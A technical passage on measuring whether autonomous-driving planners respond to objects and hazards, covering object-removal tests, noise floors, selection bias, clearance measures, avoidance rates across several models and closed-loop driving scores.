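Guo and colleagues also added an irrelevant object well clear of the vehicle's path. They tested this on a simplified planner they had designed to brake for things like mailboxes. Its stability averaged 0.82, where 1 means the plan did not change. An added object is a stricter baseline than a patch of empty road, because the resulting shift includes any mistaken reactions to irrelevant objects as well as noise. A tester who wants to find those reactions should not include them in the noise floor.

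### Input order and the relevance score

PlanT 2.0 attaches a position code to each entry in its list of objects, so its plan can change when the order does. Deleting an object may therefore shift the plan merely by moving later entries up one place. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this noise by reordering the objects without changing them. They set each noise floor at the 99th percentile of the resulting changes, which was 2.0 m/s for planned speed and 1.5 m for the planned path. An object's relevance score R is then

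R = the larger of (speed change / 2.0 m/s) and (path change / 1.5 m)

The path change is an average displacement, and an object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. The researchers applied this score to more than 80,000 simulated scenes. The table gives the score for five hypothetical responses to an object.

| Response to the object | Speed part | Path part | R | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
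| Slows from 8 to 5 m/s | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Slows from 8 to 7 m/s | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Moves steadily into a lane 3.5 m away | 0 | 1.23 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Keeps 1 m further left throughout | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | No |
| Slows by 1.8 m/s and keeps 1.2 m further left | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | No |

Dividing by the noise floor is a sensible way to compare changes in metres per second with changes in metres, because it expresses each relative to its own noise. But floors this high miss responses that could prevent a collision. If a vehicle slows from 14 to 12.1 m/s for a pedestrian, its stopping distance under braking at 6 m/s² falls from 16.3 to 12.2 m, yet R is only 0.95. A swerve that peaks at 1.5 m and returns to the lane can never count as relevant, because its average is below 1.5 m. Taking the larger of the two parts also discards the evidence when both fall just short, as in the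 table's last row.

These missed effects matter for the study's main conclusion. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use R to judge whether attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly it draws on each object, identify the objects that affect driving. On straight single-lane roads, when the weights picked out one object, that object had an R above 1 only 27.9% of the time. The researchers count the other cases as errors, but some of those objects may have slowed the vehicle by 1 or 1.5 m/s. The weights may therefore be correct more than 27.9% of the time.

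The noise floor also shows how sensitive the planner is to reordering. One reordering in a hundred changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s, even though no object moved. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez nevertheless describe the variations from reordering as small.

A tester could lower the floor by averaging over input orders. With 16 random orders, each used for both versions of the scene, the 2.0 m/s floor would fall to roughly 0.5 m/s if the variations are independent. A tester could also set a separate floor for each scene, since a single floor for all scenes reflects the least stable ones. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) did this for a flood simulator by increasing the rainfall by one part in a million and recording how much the water depth changed at each place and time. The median change was 0.023 cm, but the largest was 65.9 cm, so no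 single floor would have suited every place and time. An equivalent change in a driving test would be to move an object by a millimetre.

In their earlier tests of Autoware, Lusvarghi and colleagues counted any shift above 0 m as relevant. This rule works only if the planner gives identical output every time for the same input, and even then a shift of one millimetre counts as relevant.

### Rankings that change with the seed

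In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1 on 210 nuScenes scenes, removing one object at a time. From each scene they used the frame with the most visible objects. These frames had 6 to 32 objects each and gave 3,062 edited images. The model received a single still image from the front camera, with the inputs from its other cameras set to zero. The researchers ran the whole set with three seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by plan shift.

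The rankings changed considerably from seed to seed. The last column below shows the results expected if each run ranked 15 objects at random, which is about the average number of objects per scene. In that column, a rank counts as stable only if it holds in all three runs.

| Result over three seeds | Average displacement | Final displacement | Random ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects: kept exact rank | 5.7% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
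| Top-three objects: kept exact rank | 14.6% | 16.0% | 0.4% |
| Top-three objects: stayed in top three | 39.7% | 39.5% | 4% |
| Average gap between an object's best and worst rank | 4.7 places | 4.6 places | 7.5 places |

The rankings are far more stable than chance, so the plan shifts contain information about the objects, but they are too unstable to support a claim about any one object from a single run. Some of this instability is harmless, because a quarter of the cars shifted the plan by less than 0.054 m and the order among such small effects means little. But most objects in the top three did not stay there, and the top three are the objects a tester would report.

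Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely bases its plans on a single object, but sampling noise could produce the same pattern. They ran the model on every unedited image with three seeds, so the distances between those three plans would show how much of the shift in plans comes from sampling. The paper reports neither these distances nor any control edit. Small disturbances could have a large effect on this model's plans, since they found that its plan-generating stage amplified differences in its input for every edited image.

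The study also compares plan shift with accuracy, measured as the planning error of the model's best sampled plan. Among 360 objects that shifted the plan by more than about half a metre, the correlation between the size of the shift and the change in error was 0.03. The size of a shift therefore barely predicts whether the plan moved closer to the human driver's path or further away. Large shifts could still affect accuracy, because the correlation would also be close to zero if they greatly improved accuracy in half the scenes and greatly reduced it in the other half.

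Removing an object improved accuracy in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not simply track the most safety-critical road user. But noise that moved the plan in random directions would also improve accuracy about half the time.

### Picking the largest effect

Panda and colleagues also report that one object dominates in most scenes. For each scene, they calculate

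z = (largest shift − mean shift) / standard deviation of the shifts

The z-score averaged 2.43 and exceeded 2 in 70.5% of scenes and 3 in 22.9%, which the researchers describe as widespread dominance by a single object. But they calculated z for the object with the largest shift in each scene, so a value above 2 is less unusual than it would be if they had picked the object in advance and the shifts followed a normal distribution.

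To see what chance alone produces, suppose that the shifts follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The mean and the standard deviation of this distribution are equal. If both are 1, the largest of n values is on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 15 objects, this is 3.32, or 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. The observed average of 2.43 is only slightly higher, so it is not evidence that one object has a special role. The exponential distribution is not an extreme assumption. With the same mean as the study's cars, it would put three quarters of the shifts below 0.48 m. Three quarters of the cars' shifts were actually below 0.39 m, and the largest was 7.78 m.

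The same calculation puts z above 2 in 53% of scenes, well below the observed 70.5%, and above 3 in 24%, close to the observed 22.9%. The gap for z above 2 could come from real dominance or from simplifications in the calculation, which uses the true mean and standard deviation instead of estimating them from each scene. Estimating them also limits z to at most √(n − 1), which is 2.2 for a scene with six objects. A proper comparison would simulate each scene with its actual number of objects and calculate z in the same way as in the observed data.

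Looking for the largest effect also raises the threshold for detecting one. Suppose that no object in a scene has any effect, and that noise produces exponentially distributed shifts with a mean of 0.3 m. The shift of an object chosen in advance would exceed 0.9 m only 5% of the time. The largest of 15 shifts would average 1.0 m and exceed 1.7 m in 5% of scenes. A shift of 1.2 m is therefore good evidence of an effect if the object was chosen in advance, but poor evidence if it was chosen because it had the largest shift. Even with a floor at the 99th percentile, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use, noise would push at least one of 15 objects over it in 14% of scenes.

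The largest measured effect can mislead even without random noise. In their audit of SparseDrive, Guo and colleagues found that road users that could affect the vehicle had, on average, 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as those that could not. They also report that the most influential irrelevant road user in a single frame could shift the plan as much as a relevant one. The planner considered about 50 road users per frame. If 45 were irrelevant and their influence followed an exponential distribution, the largest influence among them would average 4.4 times the mean. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two findings may come from comparing a maximum with an average.

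An effect chosen for its size is also likely to be an overestimate, because noise probably made it look larger. Panda and colleagues could reduce this problem by using one of their three seeds to select an object and the other two to measure its effect. However, new seeds do not correct for a flawed edit, because every run contains the same flaw.

### Deciding whether an object had an effect

The following procedure tests one object in one scene. Combining results over many scenes raises separate questions about sample size.

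1. Before running the test, choose the object, the outcome and the smallest effect that would matter, such as a speed change of 0.5 m/s.
2. Run the unedited scene twice with the same seed and input order. The plans should be identical. If they differ, look for a cause, such as the planner's memory of earlier frames, and include any remaining difference in the noise floor.
3. Run the original and edited scenes with the same set of seeds in the same session. For a planner that takes a list of objects, use several input orders as well. Average the plans for each version, then measure the distance between the averages.
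4. Make at least 19 control edits in the same scene and run them with the same seeds and averaging. For an image, refill patches of empty road that match the object's size. For a list, move objects by a millimetre or make further changes to the order.
5. Count the control edits that shifted the plan at least as far as the object's removal did, and calculate p = (count + 1) / (number of control edits + 1). If none of 19 did, p is 0.05, which is a common threshold for reporting an effect.
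6. If the object is being tested because it had the largest shift, compare it with the largest shift in each of several groups of control edits. For one of 15 objects, each group needs 15 control edits, so 19 groups take 285. Choosing the object in advance is much cheaper.
7. If the shift does not stand out, report that the test detected no effect and state the noise floor. To claim that the object has no meaningful effect, show that the whole uncertainty interval is smaller than the effect chosen in step 1. Sheng and colleagues follow a rule of this type, calling two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within 5 percentage points of zero.

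## Telling avoidance from mere movement

Suppose an ego vehicle travels at 4 m/s towards a pedestrian standing in its lane, 10 m ahead of the front bumper. With the pedestrian hidden, the planner's 2.5-second plan holds that speed and ends with the bumper touching the pedestrian. With the pedestrian visible, the plan brakes at 4 m/s² for the last second and stops 2 m short. In another scene, a pedestrian stands behind a fence, and making that pedestrian visible shifts the plan 2 m sideways across an empty lane. The final displacement between the two plans is 2 m in both scenes, but only the first shift prevents a collision.

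Real planners also shift their plans without avoiding a hazard. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edited hazards such as blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces into 3,181 real nuScenes scenes. The hazards shifted the plans of seven planners by 1.25 to 2.20 m on average, yet 78% to 92% of the new plans still entered the hazard. Impromptu VLA had the largest average shift, but ST-P3, with an average shift of 1.57 m, entered the hazard least often. Plan shift was still partly informative, because the two planners whose plans shifted least, DrivoR and OmniDrive, entered the hazard most often.

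### Clearance, time to collision and required deceleration

To tell avoidance from other movement, the tester has to measure the plan against the hazard. The simplest way is to compare clearances:

clearance gain = smallest clearance with the pedestrian in view − smallest clearance with the pedestrian hidden

The tester scores both plans against the same pedestrian, as in any hiding test. The gain is 2 m in the first example and about zero in the second.

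A plan can also gain clearance by leaving the road. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and cars into the paths of driving models. In 52.0% of NAVSIM scenes, Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 planned a path that did not hit a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead. But in 28.5% of scenes that path hit something else or left the drivable area, so only 23.5% of its plans were safe. The paper's main safety score for these scenes therefore requires a plan to avoid collisions and stay on the road.

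Clearance does not show how urgent a situation is. Time to collision is the time until two road users meet if both keep their present speed and heading. According to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), Hayward introduced it in 1971. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid the collision. For a stationary pedestrian at distance d, a vehicle at speed v, and a stop 2 m short:

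time to collision = d / v

required deceleration = v² / (2 × (d − 2))

At 8 m/s with the pedestrian 10 m ahead, the time to collision is 1.25 s and the required deceleration is 64 / 16 = 4 m/s². If the vehicle waits half a second before braking, it has 6 m left and needs 8 m/s², which is about the limit for a car on a dry road.

The same time to collision can call for very different braking:

| Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Time to collision | Deceleration to stop 2 m short |
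|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 m | 1.25 s | 2.7 m/s² |
| 8 m/s | 10 m | 1.25 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 16 m/s | 20 m | 1.25 s | 7.1 m/s² |

Both measures depend on a forecast of what the road users will do. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of danger measures, notes that time to collision is infinite when the predicted paths do not meet and is much less valid at intersections. A pedestrian at the kerb therefore has an infinite time to collision until they step out. For near misses, the review describes the distance of closest encounter, the smallest predicted gap between the two road users.

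### Scenes that call for a reaction

A model has nothing to avoid if its plan would have stayed clear of the pedestrian anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore select scenes using the plan each model makes with the pedestrian removed. They count a scene as requiring a reaction if that plan comes within 1 m of where the pedestrian went in the recording.

This rule selects different scenes for each model, and a model that plans short distances will tend to have few scenes. Theodoridis and colleagues instead place each object on the human driver's path, where the front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. Every model is then tested on the same hazards, although some plans would have missed the object anyway. Scoring both plans against the object corrects for this.

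The tester should also set aside collisions that no model could prevent. In 22% of the NAVSIM cases that Theodoridis and colleagues built, even braking at 8 m/s² with half a second's warning could not prevent a collision. Excluding these cases barely changed their results, because the models avoided almost no collisions with so little warning.

Ordinary recordings contain few suitable scenes. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a vehicle was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed, since human drivers slow down earlier. Testers therefore have to add hazards or change the vehicle's speed, and either change can make the input less realistic.

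### Three versions of each scene

Yang and colleagues compare each model's plans for three versions of a scene: the original, one with the pedestrian removed, and one relit to look like night. The relit version is a control edit, because the pedestrian is still there and, in their view, the correct plan is the same. F is how far the plan shifts when the pedestrian is removed, and I is how far it shifts when the scene is relit. Both are average displacements over 2.5 seconds, the longest horizon that all six models share.

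LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were trained on NAVSIM data. All three use a front camera and the vehicle's motion, and DiffusionDriveV2 also uses a laser scanner. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 build on vision-language models. SimLingo was trained to drive in the CARLA simulator, without real images.

The researchers also tested whether the editing itself changed the plans by pasting the same kind of filled-in patch onto empty road. The plans moved only 5% to 17% as far as they did when the researchers removed the pedestrian, so flawed edits explain only a small part of F.

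Most vehicles in the NAVSIM scenes were standing still, so the researchers reran each scene with the model's speed input set to 4 and to 8 m/s. The 246 scenes, six models and three speeds gave 4,428 combinations.

### The five measures

The clearance in these tests is the distance between the planned position of the vehicle and the recorded position of the pedestrian at the same moment, minus 1.0 m for half the car's width and 0.4 m for the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues summarise each plan with four numbers:

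- **A** is 1 if the clearance always stays above zero, and 0 otherwise.
- **C** is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
- **T** is the time until the clearance first falls below 1 m, divided by 2.5 s. It is 1 if that never happens.
- **S** is the average clearance over the plan, with each value capped at 10 m.

ΔA, ΔC, ΔT and ΔS are the values with the pedestrian in view minus the values with the pedestrian removed. The five measures are:

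| Measure | What it tests | Formula | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How far the model plans to drive | Median of planned distance / human's distance | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Hazard sensitivity | Whether the pedestrian's presence in the image makes the plan safer | [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)] / 4 | At least 0.15 |
| Scaling | Whether the benefit grows with the danger | Rank correlation of hazard sensitivity with required deceleration | Above 0 |
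| Specificity | Whether the plan stays the same when no reaction is needed | exp(−F / 0.5 m) | At least 0.8 |
| Lighting ratio | Whether the pedestrian moves the plan more than the lighting does | Average F / average I | Above 1 |

The tanh function limits any change in average clearance to the range from −1 to 1, so that it cannot dominate the other three terms. Hazard sensitivity and scaling use only scenes that require a reaction, while specificity uses only scenes where no reaction is needed. A specificity of 0.8 corresponds to a plan shift of 0.11 m. The researchers chose the reference values themselves.

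Specificity and hazard sensitivity should be interpreted together, because a model that ignores every pedestrian has a perfect specificity of 1 and a hazard sensitivity of 0. Specificity can also penalise sensible caution. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb throughout the recording, the scene needs no reaction by this rule, but a careful driver might still slow down in case the pedestrian steps out.

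The table gives the results on nuScenes frames. The last column shows how many plans at a stated speed of 8 m/s hit the pedestrian, first for plans made with the pedestrian in the image and then for plans made with the pedestrian removed.

| Model | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Collisions, in view / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
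| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |
| Human driver | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | – | – | – |

Every model's hazard sensitivity was between 0.00 and 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the human. Yang and colleagues calculated the human figure by substituting the human's recorded path for the plan the model made with the pedestrian in view. This comparison is rough, because the human's path and the model's plan differ for reasons other than the pedestrian. For example, where the researchers raised the stated speed, the human may have started more slowly.

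The scaling results are less informative. When a model hardly responds, the correlation between its response and the danger mostly reflects very small numbers. Even the human reference reached only 0.13, since a driver who always yields has little room to yield more as the danger grows.

### How often the plans avoided the pedestrian

For the NAVSIM scenes, Yang and colleagues count a response as avoidance if the plan moved by at least 0.5 m and its average clearance rose by at least 0.5 m. At the recorded speed, the plan must also move more than it did when the scene was relit. This condition does not apply at the altered speeds because they did not make plans for relit scenes at those speeds.

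Of the 4,428 combinations, 787 required a reaction, and 15 of those (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. Across the 787, the median change from seeing the pedestrian was at most 0.03 m in clearance and 0.08 m in planned distance for every model.

The choice of scenes matters as much as the definition of avoidance. At the recorded speed, 35 of 1,476 combinations met all the conditions for avoidance, but only one of the 35 was among the 53 combinations that required a reaction. In the other 34, the plan moved away from a pedestrian it would have cleared by at least 1 m anyway.

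Plans that moved did not reliably move to safety. Of the 121 that moved, 43 gained clearance and 42 lost it. This even split is largely due to SimLingo, whose plans moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13. If those cases all belong to the 121, the other five models gained clearance in 30 cases and lost it in 10. DiffusionDrive reacted in few scenes, but its median gain was 2.16 m. Most of these models rarely react, but their movement does not look random because it increases clearance more often than it reduces it.

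### Looking safe by planning short

DiffusionDrive looked safe mainly because its plans were short. It planned half the distance the human drove, and 7.6% of its plans at 8 m/s hit the pedestrian. Removing the pedestrian from the image raised that figure only to 9.2%, so most of its safety did not depend on the pedestrian being visible. SimLingo planned more than twice the human's distance and had the most collisions.

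Cercola and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately. They gave VaVAM, a model that plans from video, one repeated frame instead of a moving clip. Its plans became too short to reach the obstacle, so they no longer entered it.

Exposure helps to identify such models, but Yang and colleagues calculate it from plans made with the pedestrian in view, so a model that brakes for pedestrians would also have low exposure. Also calculating it from the plans made without the pedestrian would separate the two cases. Exposure also does not explain every collision. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 planned similar distances at the recorded speeds, but 32.1% of AutoVLA's plans at 8 m/s hit the pedestrian, compared with 11.2% of Alpamayo's.

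A model that is safe only because its plans are short may become dangerous after an update that makes it drive further. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend retesting DiffusionDrive and LTF after any such update.

### When a good stop does not count as avoidance

The avoidance count depends on average clearance, which can be misleading when a planned path goes through the pedestrian. Once the vehicle is past, its distance from the pedestrian grows again, raising the average.

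Suppose a car 4 m long travels at 8 m/s, with its front bumper 8 m from a standing pedestrian and its centre 10 m away. One plan ignores the pedestrian and continues at 8 m/s. The other brakes at 5.3 m/s² and stops with the bumper 2 m short. Measured from the car's centre, the results are:

| | Drives through | Stops 2 m short | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no collision | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| C: smallest clearance, limited to 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
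| T: time before coming within 1 m | 0.38 | 1 | +0.62 |
| S: average clearance | 3.6 m | 3.8 m | +0.2 m |

Hazard sensitivity handles this case well, scoring the stop at 0.70. But average clearance rises by only 0.2 m, so the stop would not count as genuine avoidance. If the pedestrian were 2 m closer and the car braked at 6.4 m/s² to stop 1 m short, average clearance would fall by 1.4 m, and the criterion would count a successful emergency stop as a move towards the pedestrian.

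The 1.9% figure may therefore be too low, especially at 8 m/s, where a plan that ignores a nearby pedestrian passes them early. The same problem may explain some of SimLingo's apparent moves towards pedestrians, since its plans extend so far. Using the smallest clearance instead of the average would fix this problem.

The paper also reports results that do not depend on average clearance. The stop in the example shortens the plan from 20 m to 6 m, whereas the median change in planned distance was at most 0.08 m. A minority of plans could have included hard braking without much effect on the median, but the collision rates suggest that any such minority was small. Having the pedestrian in view lowered collision rates by at most 3 percentage points for any model, and raised them for SimLingo and AutoVLA.

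The clearance formula also errs in the models' favour, because it subtracts half the car's width in every direction although the car is about 4 m long. If a plan's positions refer to the car's centre, a plan that ends with the bumper touching the pedestrian still has a clearance of about 1 m, so the test would count some late stops as safe.

### How strong the relighting is

Relighting moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did, with lighting ratios from 0.23 to 0.47. But the ratio depends on how much the tester darkens the image. Yang and colleagues' settings reduce a pixel at 50% brightness to about 10% before changing its colour. *Lost in Fog* (2026), another test of driving models, multiplies brightness by 0.4, which would leave the same pixel at 20%. If the plan shift were proportional to the strength of the relighting, halving that strength would double every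 ratio and raise DiffusionDriveV2's from 0.47 to 0.94.

Real effects may not follow such a simple rule. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), one camera disturbance affected the model's output most at the fourth of five strengths, but the drive failed only at the fifth. A tester who compares other effects with that of relighting should therefore report the ratio at several strengths.

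A low ratio is also not always a fault. The formula does not exclude scenes where the pedestrian requires no reaction, and there a perfect driver would have an F of zero and so a ratio of zero. Night may also justify slower driving, and the separate detection program could not find the pedestrian in about 10% of the relit images. The direction of the change does look like a fault, because DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to drive 37%, 16% and 12% faster in the dark and passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the pedestrian.

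*Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) uses a control that matches the edit more closely. The edit covers the hazard with simulated glare or dirt on the lens, and the control places the same glare or dirt elsewhere at the same height in the image. Covering the hazard changed the models' plans, but the control did not. With the hazard covered, AutoVLA kept its speed or drove faster, and collided more often.

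AutoVLA therefore relies on some road users, despite its hazard sensitivity of 0.02 in the other test. One likely reason for the difference is that the nearest hazard was a car in 429 of Guo and Song's 691 scenes and a pedestrian in only 170. The control is also imperfect, because a hazard on the vehicle's path is usually near the middle of the image, so covering it hides more of the road ahead than a patch at the side does.

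### A stated speed that contradicts the images

Raising the stated speed makes the plan reach the pedestrian, but the images may still show a stationary car. The contradiction is clearest for AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, which receive several past frames. If the car is waiting at a red light, even a single frame makes a stated speed of 8 m/s implausible.

A planner may rely more on the vehicle's stated motion than on its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found this for one planner by adding noise to each input separately. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the vehicle's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. A low avoidance rate at an altered speed could therefore mean that the model gives speed too much weight, rather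 than that it would ignore the pedestrian in a consistent scene.

The results at the recorded speed do not have this problem. At that speed, one of the 53 combinations that called for a reaction showed avoidance, which is also 1.9%. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

Theodoridis and colleagues reduced the contradiction by using 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead and changing only the stated speed. They tested three models that receive a single frame, so no past images could conflict with the stated speed. When the vehicle was 1.5 seconds away, braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough to stop in time, but at most 1% of the plans were safe. At two seconds, 23% to 29% were safe.

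### What survives the objections

The exact rate of 1.9% is unreliable, and so is any conclusion based on the lighting ratio alone. The broader finding that many current models respond weakly to hazards in their path still holds for several models, because tests without the same flaws reproduce it.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested six models, each on the kind of data it was trained on, and scored 4 seconds of each plan instead of 2.5. They also ran the two Alpamayo models on NAVSIM, where the camera input differs from the kind those models are built for. They did not change the stated speed, and they inserted the object into every relevant camera view and past frame. For five of the models, the table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of plans that were safe when the model could see an object two seconds ahead. Even at 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, braking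 at about 2.8 m/s² would have stopped the vehicle before it reached a stationary object at that distance.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.90 | +0.96 | +3.26 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.40 | +0.40 | +1.89 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.09 | +2.08 | +5.61 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.22 | +0.71 | +2.26 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.71 | +17.63 | +28.81 |
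| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's data | +35.12 | +35.69 | +25.65 |

AutoVLA's weak response to pedestrians therefore appears in both studies. Alpamayo 1.5 had a hazard sensitivity of only 0.01 on nuScenes, where Yang and colleagues could only approximate the camera views it expects. It responded clearly on Nvidia's data, which is close to its training data, although 62% of its plans for the standing pedestrian were still unsafe. A weak response to unfamiliar camera images therefore doesn't show that a model ignores pedestrians in general.

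Low scores mean little if the test cannot detect a good reaction. To see whether a model could learn to react, Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained ReCogDrive on a mix of edited scenes that required braking and scenes where the object stood off the path. Averaged over all objects and distances, the gain from seeing the hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. The test can therefore detect avoidance when a model has learned it. The share of safe plans also rose from 6.8% to 54.2% on the 308 real scenes with a stopped vehicle, so flaws in the inserted objects do not explain the improvement.

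The remaining objection is that these plans are never carried out, so a model that reacts too late in one plan might still correct itself in the next. Cercola and colleagues tested this by running Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator on 24 scenes where the vehicle would hit a stopped car unless it braked. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its driving when the other car kept moving, but still hit the stopped car in 13 scenes. The model did respond to the car ahead in the right way, but often too weakly to stop in time.

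## Measuring collisions and route completion in closed loop

A simulated drive can show whether a model responds to a hazard in time. But the two drives in a pair diverge, so the tester has to decide where to stop comparing them, as well as what to record.

### Carrying an edit through a drive

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 8 m/s and a pedestrian stands in its lane, 20 m ahead of the front bumper. To test whether seeing the pedestrian prevents a collision, the tester hides the pedestrian from the model but leaves them on the road. The test has five steps:

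1. Drive to a point just before the model could react to the pedestrian, and save the state of the simulator, the random seeds and the model's memory.
2. Continue twice from that state, once with the pedestrian visible and once with the pedestrian hidden.
3. In the second run, delete the pedestrian from the model's input at every time step for as long as the edit lasts.
4. In both runs, let the controller carry out the first part of each plan, update the scene, and give the model its next input from the vehicle's new position.
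5. End both runs at the same place on the road, and compare what happened on the way.

The tester should also run an edit that changes nothing, to check that the simulator reproduces the original run. *LaWanle*, which tests driving models on 269 turns in three simulators, did this and reproduced the original runs exactly. In two of the three simulators, however, a drive that started at the turn did not always end the same way as the full drive. In such a simulator, the original and edited runs should both start at the beginning of the route, with the edit switched on partway through the edited run.

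The edit has to last long enough that the vehicle can't avoid the collision by braking once the pedestrian reappears. If the pedestrian reappears after one second, the vehicle has 12 m left and needs only 5.3 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². After two seconds, it has 4 m left and hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s, even if it brakes immediately at the same rate. The shorter edit therefore tests whether the model can recover after briefly losing sight of the pedestrian, rather than whether it needs to see the pedestrian at all.

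The consequences can also come after the vehicle has passed the object. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) describes how the model TransFuser++ moves into the oncoming lane to pass a construction site in CARLA. The model plans to return to its own lane while the traffic cones are in the camera image, but once they leave the image, it plans to stay in the oncoming lane, and the vehicle often hits oncoming traffic. Nobody edited these scenes, but a tester who hid the cones and counted only collisions with cones would miss this kind of failure.

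### Replayed and reactive traffic

The other road users can either repeat recorded movements or react to the ego vehicle. Replay keeps their movements identical in both runs, which makes the runs easier to compare. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, train their model partly with reactive traffic but test it with replayed traffic, because the result would otherwise depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave. They also warn that a model trained with replay can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to come.

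Replay can also make seeing a pedestrian look dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes for a visible pedestrian, and a replayed car behind it continues at its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle. If the pedestrian is hidden, the ego vehicle doesn't slow down, so the car behind doesn't hit it. The tester can avoid this by counting only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault.

Reactive traffic responds more realistically, but it also lets an edit change the hazards. In one CARLA scenario that Gerstenecker and colleagues analyse, a parked car pulls out at a time that depends on the ego vehicle's speed. If PlanT 2.0 brakes early, the car pulls out later than it ever did in training, and the model accelerates into it. An edit that changes the ego vehicle's speed would therefore also change when the parked car moves.

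A scripted pedestrian can cause a similar problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues include only moving pedestrians in PlanT 2.0's input, because otherwise the model might wait for a pedestrian whom the simulator won't move until the vehicle comes closer. If a tester made such a pedestrian visible to the model, the vehicle might never finish its route, more because of the script than because of the model's caution.

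### Where two runs stop being comparable

Suppose the ego vehicle slows for the visible pedestrian and reaches the next traffic light two seconds later than it does with the pedestrian hidden. If the light turns red in those two seconds, the runs are soon half a minute apart, and the vehicle meets different cars at every later junction. If it then collides with one of them 800 m further on in one run, the edit did contribute to the collision, but a slightly different delay might have prevented it, so the collision is almost no evidence about whether the model relies on the pedestrian for safety.

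Small differences in the starting state can change the outcome. In one simulator, LaWanle started each turn from eight different states, with changes such as 0.5 m to the side, 3° in heading or 1 m/s in speed. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others, compared with 69% for AutoVLA.

LaWanle also rotated the vehicle by 4° as it entered junctions where it had previously turned successfully. When the rotation was towards the side each model handled worse, three models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the vehicle 5 cm sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs. An edit that leaves the vehicle at a slightly different angle could therefore cause a failure at the next junction.

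A failure also prevents later events. On Odyssey, one of the three simulators, the six released models never reached 16% to 40% of the turns, usually because the vehicle had left its route and the simulator had ended the drive. A vehicle whose drive ends early has fewer chances to collide, so the total number of collisions can make it look safer.

Comparing runs over a short stretch of road avoids most of these problems. LaWanle scores each turn from 20 m before the junction to 5 m past it. For a pedestrian, the stretch could run from the start of the edit until the vehicle has passed them and settled back into its lane. It should end at a set location rather than after a set time, because a slower vehicle covers less ground in the same time. The tester also needs a time limit in case the vehicle stops and doesn't start again.

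### Collisions, completion and the driving score

Benchmarks in CARLA report several outcomes for whole routes:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Collisions per kilometre, or the share of routes with at least one collision |
| Route completion | Percentage of the route that the vehicle drives |
| Infraction score | A number that starts at 1, which each infraction multiplies by a penalty factor |
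| Driving score | Route completion × infraction score, averaged over routes |
| Success rate | Share of routes that the vehicle completes in time and without an infraction |

The penalty factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. If a vehicle completes 80% of a route, hits one car and runs one red light, its infraction score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and its driving score is 80 × 0.42 = 33.6.

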